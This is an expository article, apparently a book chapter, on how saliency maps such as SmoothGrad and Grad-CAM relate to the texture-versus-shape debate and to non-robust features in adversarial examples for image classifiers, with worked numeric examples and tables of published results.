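SmoothGrad changed the ReLU network's map considerably but barely changed the SoftPlus network's map, which had little fine variation to remove. Researchers can therefore train a smoother network instead of explaining a surrogate of a sharp one, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the raw gradient map had an expected frequency of 0.263. SmoothGrad lowered it only to 0.247, while Grad-CAM lowered it by about half, to 0.133. This is consistent with the idea that SmoothGrad mostly preserves spatial detail and Grad-CAM starts from a coarse grid.

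The difference between two maps' expected frequencies is a weak substitute for a distance between the maps. Turning a map upside down leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so the estimated gap is zero even if the highlight has moved from the dog to the sky. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage, which it is for measuring how fine-grained a map is, but it is a serious fault for measuring faithfulness. For example, the maps (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (−1, +1, −1, +1) have the same expected frequency, yet they show opposite directions for every pixel's effect.

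A large estimated gap shows that smoothing has changed the map, but a small one, such as the 0.007 for Integrated Gradients, shows only that the two maps are about equally grainy. Checking whether they highlight the same pixels requires comparing them directly.

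## Texture cues under an object-shaped heat map

Two networks may use different features even when their heat maps highlight the same pixels. Fur covers an animal, so a heat map that highlights the animal is consistent with a network that recognised the fur or one that recognised the outline. Researchers have argued for years about whether image classifiers mostly use texture or shape. The maps alone can't settle this, so the best evidence comes from changing the photographs.

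### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture cues disagree. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, such as close-ups of animal skin, from 16 everyday categories. All four convolutional networks they tested had classified these photographs correctly.

Style transfer combined the pictures by adjusting an image until a network's activations matched those of one picture at each position, and the correlations between the network's detectors matched those of another. These correlations don't depend on position, so the first picture supplies the layout and the second supplies the texture. This produced 1,280 images, including one of a cat with elephant skin.

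People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of the 16 categories. When their answer matched one of the two cues, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. This percentage, known as shape bias, was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. It excludes answers that matched neither cue, and both people and networks gave a substantial number of those.

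Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%. The same network design can therefore learn to prefer texture or shape, depending on the training images.

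A network that ignores texture may still not use the whole shape. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) gave networks an original photograph and two versions that kept its local patterns but scrambled their arrangement. They tested whether each network's internal representation singled out the original, where chance is one in three. The normally trained ResNet-50 succeeded in 69.4% of trials, the stylized one in 52.6%, and people in 85.5%. The stylized network seems to have learned local details that survive style transfer. A SmoothGrad map of one stylized network still concentrated on an owl's eye.

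### Classifying from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify a photograph without access to the whole object. They altered ResNet-50 so that it scores each small patch of the photograph separately and averages the scores, and they called the resulting networks BagNets. Because the average ignores where the patches are, a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a picture of a bicycle.

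A BagNet using 33-pixel-wide patches of 224-pixel-wide photographs had the right answer among its top five 87.6% of the time, and one using 17-pixel patches did so 80.5% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 92.9%, so small patches contain most of what a network needs for ImageNet. They are much less useful for stylized images. Geirhos and colleagues found that a BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylized ones.

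A BagNet's success shows that local evidence can be enough to classify a photograph, but an ordinary network might still use something else. Brendel and Bethge therefore covered the 100 small squares that a BagNet ranked highest in each photograph and ran an ordinary ResNet-50 on the result. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.26 when the squares came from the 17-pixel BagNet's ranking, but only to 0.53 when they came from the ResNet's own raw gradient map. The two networks apparently depend on many of the same parts of a photograph.

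### The challenge to the texture finding

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues found three faults in the cue-conflict experiment. The transferred "texture" also carried colour and pieces of local shape. It filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape.

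Background texture considerably affects measured shape bias. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Fel and colleagues removed the conflicting texture from the background but left it on the object. This raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylized training did on the original test.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs, instead of putting cues in conflict. They shuffled square pieces of the picture, smoothed surfaces with a filter that spares strong edges, or removed colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

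| | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts. They also show that better training greatly reduces this reliance.

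The texture result is weaker than it looks because, by the study's own measure, the filter left about half of the texture in place. The shuffling result is also open to another reading, because a network that classified from 33-pixel patches of any kind, including texture, would probably do badly on the shuffled pictures. Cutting a photograph into 36 pieces makes each piece about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches fit inside a piece without crossing a seam.

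Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with uniform statistics as texture, even rows of bottles, though each bottle has its own shape. Burgert and colleagues count a bottle's contour as local shape. The wrinkles in an elephant's skin could count as texture or as local shape.

The two experiments also measure different things, and both results could be correct for the same network. For example, an outline might add 2 to the score of its class and a texture might add 3.

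| Image | "Cat" score | "Elephant" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without fur texture | 2 | 0 | Cat |
| Fur texture without outline | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat outline with elephant skin | 2 | 3 | Elephant |

This network can work without texture, but it still follows texture over another cue when the two conflict. These findings are compatible because suppressing a cue tests whether a network needs it, not which cue determines the output when two disagree.

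Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that shape bias does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The usual scoring also considers only the 16 categories in the test. When the team allowed any ImageNet label as an answer, convolutional networks identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

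The replacement test by Kim, Lee and colleagues shows each cue separately, in cleaner images, and gives a network more credit the higher it ranks the right label. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the test used ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A balanced score on those categories shows that the network can use both cues, but not which one it used for a photograph of a cat, where both are available.

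I would not call ResNet-50 simply "texture-biased" on this evidence.

 resNet-50 does lean on small-scale patterns far more than people do, and on that point the results of Geirhos and colleagues and of Burgert and colleagues agree.

Which cues a network relies on also depends on the kind of images it was trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures lost the most accuracy when texture was smoothed, while networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

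### Transformers and vision-language models

Newer designs rely less on local patterns, but training seems to matter at least as much as design. In the suppression tests, the plain vision transformer did about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training. The model closest to people was CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions.

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy.

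CLIP's shape bias is just as sensitive to wording. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) measured it at 80% with one prompt and 57% with a combination of 80 prompts. They also turned image generators into classifiers by choosing the label that best helped the generator reconstruct a picture. One of these, Imagen, had a shape bias of 99%, slightly above the human average.

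*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders still mostly follow texture on a cue-conflict set of small images, and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape.

### Where a network looks and what it uses there

Smoothing can erase the difference between a texture cue and an outline. Suppose a cat's leg is 16 pixels wide and the heat map shows the average score for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. If one network uses the fur, each of the 16 pixels across the leg might score 1, while if another uses the outline, the two edge pixels might score 8 each and the rest zero. The average is 1 in both cases, so the two networks get the same heat map.

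ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of "tabby cat". A heat map for that answer could be a blob over the cat, which would fit either shape or texture as the cue. Giving the cat elephant skin separates the two cues. For that version, the network's top answers were "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. All other classes, including every breed of cat, shared the remaining probability of about 0.1%.

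A blob over the animal would be just as unhelpful for explaining the "Indian elephant" answer, because a viewer might think the network had mistaken the cat's ears or legs for an elephant's. Comparing the two images rules that out, because the outline stayed the same while the answer changed. The comparison comes close to testing the effect of removing the cat's original surface, although style transfer also changed the colour and the background.

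A BagNet's heat map is exact because the class score is the average of the patch scores. Brendel and Bethge write that in these maps "most evidence lies around the shapes of objects". But the average doesn't depend on how the patches are arranged, so a BagNet can't be using the overall shape that its heat map seems to trace.

Researchers sometimes infer which cue a network uses from the shape of the highlight. In *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020), Mishra, Shah and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a network trained partly on texture-suppressed images with maps from an ordinary one. They took the first network's wider maps, which included the outlines of objects, to suggest attention to overall shape, and the ordinary network's narrower maps to suggest attention to texture. They may be right about those networks, but a wide highlight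 could equally come from a network responding to fur that covers the whole animal.

Heat maps can lead other readers to the same conclusion. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment in which people explained a network's answers. Those who saw heat maps mentioned features such as legs, tail and outline more often, while those who didn't see them mentioned colour and background more often. A heat map can highlight a tail, but it can't show that a colour such as brown mattered.

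According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heat maps from bird classifiers usually highlight the head or upper body and look almost identical across species. The species differ in colour, texture and form, but the maps don't show which of these the network used.

### Whether noise removes the texture being measured

SmoothGrad keeps finer spatial detail than a coarse heat map, but it computes its gradients on noisy copies of the image, and the noise may hide the texture. This would be one case of a possibility that Smilkov and colleagues left open, that noise disturbs some textures more than others.

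A rough calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose that fur makes pixels alternately 10 brightness steps lighter and darker than average, and that a detector adds up n pixels with signs that match this pattern. The fur contributes 10n to the total. With 10% noise, each pixel typically moves by about 25 steps, so the noise in the total is about 25√n.

| Pattern | Pixels in the detector | Signal | Typical noise at 10% | Typical noise at 20% |
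|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint fur, 10 steps | 9 | 90 | 75 | 150 |
| Faint fur, 10 steps | 49 | 490 | 175 | 350 |
| Strong edge, 60 steps | 9 | 540 | 75 | 150 |

At 20% noise, the small detector can no longer pick out the fur reliably, while a detector of the same size for a strong edge still works well. Noise can change the network's gradient because real detectors have thresholds, whereas the gradient of a plain weighted sum would stay the same. With this much noise, the fur detector may respond to a bare wall almost as often as to fur. The averaged map would then favour outlines because the noisy copies no longer show the fur clearly, even if the network used the fur in the original photograph.

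Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise used in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. This raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%, and also adding noise to the test images raised it to 78%. The second increase fits the idea that noise hides texture, though the evidence is indirect. But accuracy on a range of unusual images fell from 57% to 43%, and a network trained on noise may not react like the ordinary networks that people explain with SmoothGrad.

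Other results suggest that the effect is limited. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, made SmoothGrad maps with 10% noise for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The maps were noisy for the ordinary networks and mostly followed contours for the adversarially trained ones. Raw gradient maps led them to the same conclusion, so the noise in SmoothGrad probably didn't create the difference between the networks. The owl's eye in the map by Wen and colleagues also shows that a small local feature can survive the averaging, although an eye has much stronger contrast than most fur.

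Besides examining the maps, Zhang and Zhu tested each network on repainted versions of images it had classified correctly. On one dataset, the ordinary network still recognised 7% of the repainted images, compared with 15 to 21% for the adversarially trained networks. However, Kim, Lee and colleagues used cleaner cues and found no significant effect of adversarial training on shape preference. A map that follows contours is therefore weak evidence that the network prefers shape.

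To test this conjecture directly, researchers could add increasing noise to cue-conflict images and record an ordinary network's answers and SmoothGrad maps. If the answers switched from texture to shape at the noise levels used for the maps, the maps would reflect a different decision from the one the network makes on the clean image. None of these studies reports this experiment, so the conjecture remains open.

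### Fine-grained maps without a smoothness constraint

Another approach avoids both noise and blurring. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, look for the smallest deletion that changes a network's answer. Their method, FGVis, gives every colour value in the image a number m between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and adjusts these numbers to minimise

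probability of the class + λ × total amount deleted,

where λ sets the penalty for deleting more. The deleted values form the map.

Earlier methods of this kind used coarse or smoothed masks because an unconstrained mask can create misleading patterns instead of removing evidence. When Wagner and colleagues tried to use such masks to make a network predict an unrelated class, they succeeded for all 1,000 test images. FGVis prevents this by not letting any unit inside the network respond more strongly to the altered image than to the original. With that rule, the success rate was 0.2% or lower on all four networks, and the masks could stay sharp.

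Most of the pixels that FGVis highlighted formed edges of the object. It could highlight edges even if the network relied on texture, because it searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Deleting a thin line of pixels is a small change, and it disrupts any local pattern that crosses the line. Wagner and colleagues didn't test the method on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, which would show whether the masks look different when texture decides the answer.

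The masks also vary with the type of network. In *HyenaPixel* (2024), FGVis masks for transformers are smoother and denser than those for older convolutional networks, and they cover plain areas such as the roof of a house. A map can therefore be smooth because of the network, even if the researcher did no smoothing.

For colour, Wagner and colleagues did test whether the network used what their maps showed. Because FGVis treats each colour value separately, its maps can keep or lose an object's colour. Maps for school buses were mostly yellow, while those for minivans showed mainly edges in no consistent colour. They then swapped the colour channels in photographs that the network had classified correctly. Only 8.3% of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans.

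## Features that attackers can exploit

Anyone who suspects that a network relies on fur can check whether the photograph contains fur, but networks also respond to patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, usually by too little to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The alteration tends to look like meaningless speckle when magnified, and so does a raw gradient map.

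In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary photographs also contain these patterns, and that networks use them to get answers right. If so, an explanation of an ordinary answer may need to include them. They added that some methods, such as SmoothGrad, make explanations more readable by building in expectations of how an explanation should look, and that this hides predictive features.

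### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is. They rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E means the average over all images. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label. A useful feature is robustly useful if

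E[lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero, where δ can be any change that the attacker is allowed to make. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for γ = 0. It helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

The permitted changes usually have a maximum length, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Ilyas and colleagues allowed a length of up to 3 on ImageNet photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 3, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each value by about two brightness steps out of 255.

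Suppose two patterns distinguish the classes, one fine and faint, the other broad and strong. Each pattern's strength is how far the image lies along that pattern's direction.

| | Fine pattern | Broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength in the two classes | +1 and −1 | +10 and −10 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 0.5 | 10 |
| E[y · f(x)] on ordinary images | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| E[y · f(x)] after the worst change of length 3 | −1.79 | 0.49 |

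The fine pattern predicts the label better on ordinary images. If strengths follow a bell curve, its sign gives the right label 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the broad pattern. But a change of length 3 can lower the strength of either pattern by 3, which reverses the fine pattern and only weakens the broad one. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using the fine pattern.

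### Rebuilding a dataset without non-robust features

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. They trained a network adversarially and used it to rebuild the training set:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and record the activations it produces in the network's last layer before the class scores.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
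3. Adjust the second image in small steps until its activations match the recorded ones.
4. Add the adjusted image to the new training set with the label "dog".

The adjustments add the features of the dog that the adversarially trained network responds to. Everything else comes from an unrelated photograph, so it shouldn't help to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they rebuilt the training set a second time using an ordinary network's activations.

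| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under attacks of length 0.25 | Under attacks of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the changed images produced a fairly robust network. This suggests that vulnerability depends on the features in the data as well as on the training method.

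Later results make this experiment less convincing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with an attack that could change every value by up to 8/255. Under this attack, the network trained on rebuilt images was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks still worked by manipulating predictive features, so the rebuilding had not removed the non-robust ones.

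### Training on photographs with the wrong labels

The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They made a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Alter the image slightly, by a length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
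4. Replace the correct label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the target class at random, and in another they always used the next class on the list, so that every dog was labelled "frog". They ran both experiments on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

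| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The new network was trained only on photographs that a person would consider mislabelled, yet it did far better than guessing on unaltered ones. With random targets, the visible content of an image is almost unrelated to its label, so the network could reliably learn the labels only from the alterations. If the alterations exploited quirks of the original network, learning to recognise them would not help the new one classify unaltered photographs, which don't contain them. Its accuracy on those photographs implies that real pictures of frogs contain some of the same imperceptible patterns that the alterations added to pictures of other animals.

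The version with the next class is a harder test, because a network that learned to call dog shapes "frog" would fit its training set well but get almost every real dog wrong. The 43.7% therefore shows that the network learned the faint patterns, even though it could have fit the training set using plainly visible features instead.

The information came from the original network, which had learned from correct labels, but it could reach the new network only through the choice of alterations, so the alterations must contain it.

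Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the adversarial perturbations might also carry faint traces of robust features. He calculated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy when the targets were random. His calculation leaves most of the accuracy unexplained, and the traces can't easily explain the results when each image's target was the next class, because the robust features in those images mostly point to the wrong answer.

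Other researchers have reproduced the effect. Crawford and colleagues obtained accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tried random targets on five sets of small medical images. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

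Mouton and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes when adversarial training discourages networks from using non-robust features. Accuracy on the tissue slides fell from 89% to 76%, but on slides that the researchers had degraded with blur, noise and similar faults, it rose from 25% to 46%. A hospital might reasonably prefer either network, but a map that hides the faint patterns would make the two hard to tell apart.

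### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some attacks don't use predictive features. Nakkiran looked for alterations that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same images, still gave the correct answer. These alterations fooled their target 99% of the time. They led a newly trained network to the same mistake only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks.

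He then repeated the experiment with the next class, using these alterations. The new network classified 2.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 33.2% for a network trained on ordinary attacks. It had learned to call dogs "frog" because the alterations contained nothing more useful.

Nakkiran also built a task that has no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. Each image was almost entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image after changes of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

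Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their view, since other networks learn nothing from alterations that don't fool them.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They measured how much an alteration changed the outputs of four other networks of the same design, relative to the usual difference between images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network, and a value near 1 means the other networks also respond as they would to a different class. For CIFAR-10 attacks that changed each value by at most 1/255, 64% of the successful ones scored below 0.1. When the limit was 8/255, only 0.2% did. So the smallest attacks mostly exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly exploit features that many networks share.

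### Whether the features are real

A pattern that predicts labels may still carry little information about the object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They built one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, taking both kinds of feature from networks trained with labels. They then trained four kinds of network on each set. One learned from labels, one learned to match altered copies of an image, one to fill in hidden patches, and one to remove noise.

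Li and colleagues then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each learner had learned, and divided this by the result with ordinary images to get a score. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs but poorly between learning methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

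This is a good reason not to treat the patterns as facts about frogs, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of an explanation of a network that learned from labels, because that network may still depend on them.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has proposed that some non-robust features may be artefacts, a category between real patterns and noise. Artefacts are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This could mislead a naive listener, but weather radar uses the same effect to measure how fast a storm is approaching. Buckner thinks researchers should find out how non-robust features arise before deciding whether to discard them or rely on them.

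Such an artefact arises while the network processes the image, not when someone draws the map. The class score can depend on the artefact, so the map should show it even if its origin is odd.

### Many features in the same directions

One possible explanation for such patterns is the way networks store features. Each feature may correspond to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

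Suppose the direction for "whiskers" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features, and the network ignores any whisker signal below 0.3. An ordinary photograph might fully activate three of those features, which adds 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, too little to have an effect. An attacker could activate all 100 at a strength of 0.1. Each contributes 0.005, so the total is 0.5, and the network responds as if it had detected whiskers. The features have nothing else in common, which would explain why the alteration looks like speckle.

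*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but left open how far this explained attacks on real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes the vulnerability to overlapping features.

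The evidence is less direct for ResNet18, a real image classifier. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few components from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active components in the last stage from about 126 to 351. But reconstruction might be easier for another reason, such as more repetitive activations, and nobody knows how to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on attacks.

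Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from altered, wrongly labelled images because the alterations are mixtures of useful features. This explanation requires features to overlap in similar ways in separately trained networks. Otherwise, a mixture that activates a whisker feature in one network would not activate it in another.

If the account is right, interference may not affect an ordinary answer because it stays below the threshold. An explanation of that answer could omit interference and still pass an elimination test, but an explanation of the attack would have to include it.

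### Whether averaging hides an exploitable direction

SmoothGrad adds far more noise than an attacker would. A 224 by 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 has a typical length of

0.15 × √150,528 ≈ 58,

which is about 19 times the length of an attack of 3. It would be natural to assume that averaging over so much noise removes anything an attacker could use.

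The noise's length is misleading because it is spread over 150,528 independent directions. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15 along any one direction fixed in advance. An attack concentrates its whole length in one direction and moves the input 20 times that far along it.

For the fine pattern with averages of +1 and −1, noise of 0.15 lowers accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.2%, while an attack of length 3 lowers it almost to zero. The noisy copies still contain the pattern. If the network's response to the pattern is roughly a weighted sum, the pattern appears with the same sign in the gradient of every copy, so averaging the gradients leaves it in the map.

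Smoothing hides a direction only if the score rises and falls quickly along it. The table shows the SmoothGrad shrinking factor from the ripple example, calculated for waves of different widths with noise of 0.15.

| Distance from crest to trough | Share of the slope that remains |
|---|---|
| 3 | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.0015% |

Averaging leaves a feature almost unchanged if reversing it takes a change of length 3, but removes a feature that reverses within a length of 0.1. VarGrad would still detect the removed feature.

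The predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues describe probably belong nearer the top of the table, and Nakkiran's bugs, which are built not to fool other networks, nearer the bottom. Crawford and colleagues tested both kinds of adversarial example with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, while the bugs returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. Plots of the network's error around these images also showed much narrower dips for the bugs. None of the random changes was Gaussian noise, so these results support the comparison with SmoothGrad only indirectly.

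The calculation is also limited to one direction at a time. Noise of length 58 disturbs the whole picture, and a network may respond differently to a faint pattern when everything around it is noisy. Researchers could check this by computing the SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network, taking a short step along a known attack direction, and comparing the change in score with the change the map predicts.

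A direction can remain after averaging and still be invisible to someone looking at the map. For example, a gradient might have two parts of equal length, one spread evenly over all 150,528 values and the other confined to an eye 20 pixels wide and 20 high, which has 1,200 values. An attacker gains equally from a small step along either part, but each value in the eye is about 11 times as large as each value in the spread-out part, so the map shows a bright eye on a nearly black background. Taking absolute values also removes the signs, which are needed to reconstruct the attack.

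The criticism that SmoothGrad hides predictive features is therefore too broad if it refers to the values in the map, but fairer if it refers to the image drawn from them.

### Blurring the map and filtering the photograph

Blurring a finished map is more destructive, because its effect depends on how fine the pattern is in the image, not on how quickly the score changes. It erased the four-pixel classifier's entire rule, even though the classifier's score was a weighted sum.

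In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary predictions depend on fine patterns by filtering the photographs themselves. They ran an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet images and sorted the images by which network was right. They then removed detail above a chosen spatial frequency and tested the ordinary network again.

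| Networks that were right on the original image | Number of images | Ordinary network's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ordinary network | 5,002 | 23.7%, down from 100% (cut-off of 30) |
| Only the adversarially trained network | 2,140 | 31.8%, up from 0% (cut-off of 50) |
| Both | 33,071 | 85.1%, down from 100% (cut-off of 50) |

Zhang and colleagues used a cut-off of 30, which removes patterns that repeat more often than about every 7 pixels. Without those patterns, the ordinary network lost three quarters of the correct answers that only it had given. The FORGrad filter of Muzellec and colleagues, which works on gradients, has a lower cut-off of 10 for one kind of map, so maps of that kind can't show the patterns that Zhang and colleagues removed.

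Fine detail also misled the network, since removing it corrected the network's answer for nearly a third of the images in the second row. Zhang and colleagues call these patterns "natural jammers". When they transplanted the fine detail of these images onto other photographs, the network gave the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. The detail misleads the network only in combination with the broad structure of its own image, so a map of the fine pattern alone would not explain the mistake either.

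The sorting of the images exaggerates both effects. The ordinary network was right on every image in the first group and wrong on every image in the second, so accuracy could only fall in the first and rise in the second. Many of these images are probably borderline cases, where any small change would alter the network's answer. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 jammed images out of their group and 873 new ones in.

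The third group is less open to this objection because both networks had been right. Filtering at a cut-off of 50 removed about 4,900 correct answers in that group and added about 680 among the jammed images. Some of the losses may have occurred because filtered photographs differ from those the network was trained on. Even so, the figures do not support a general assumption that fine detail is clutter.

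### Why adversarially trained networks have cleaner gradients

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, because the attacker keeps reversing them during training. Ilyas and colleagues calculated this effect for a classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, with classes that follow normal distributions. Ordinary training gives each independent pattern a weight equal to its class average divided by its variance. In the earlier example, the fine pattern gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and the broad one gets 10/100 = 0.1. The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, so the fine pattern is 40 times as strong as the broad one in the raw gradient map.

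In their solution, adversarial training acts as though every pattern varied more than it does. The exact formula is complicated, but adding 10 to both variances gives roughly the same result.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (simplified) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the fine pattern | 4 | 0.098 |
| Weight on the broad pattern | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 98.7% | 86.6% |
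| Accuracy under attacks of length 3 | 0.1% | 74.7% |

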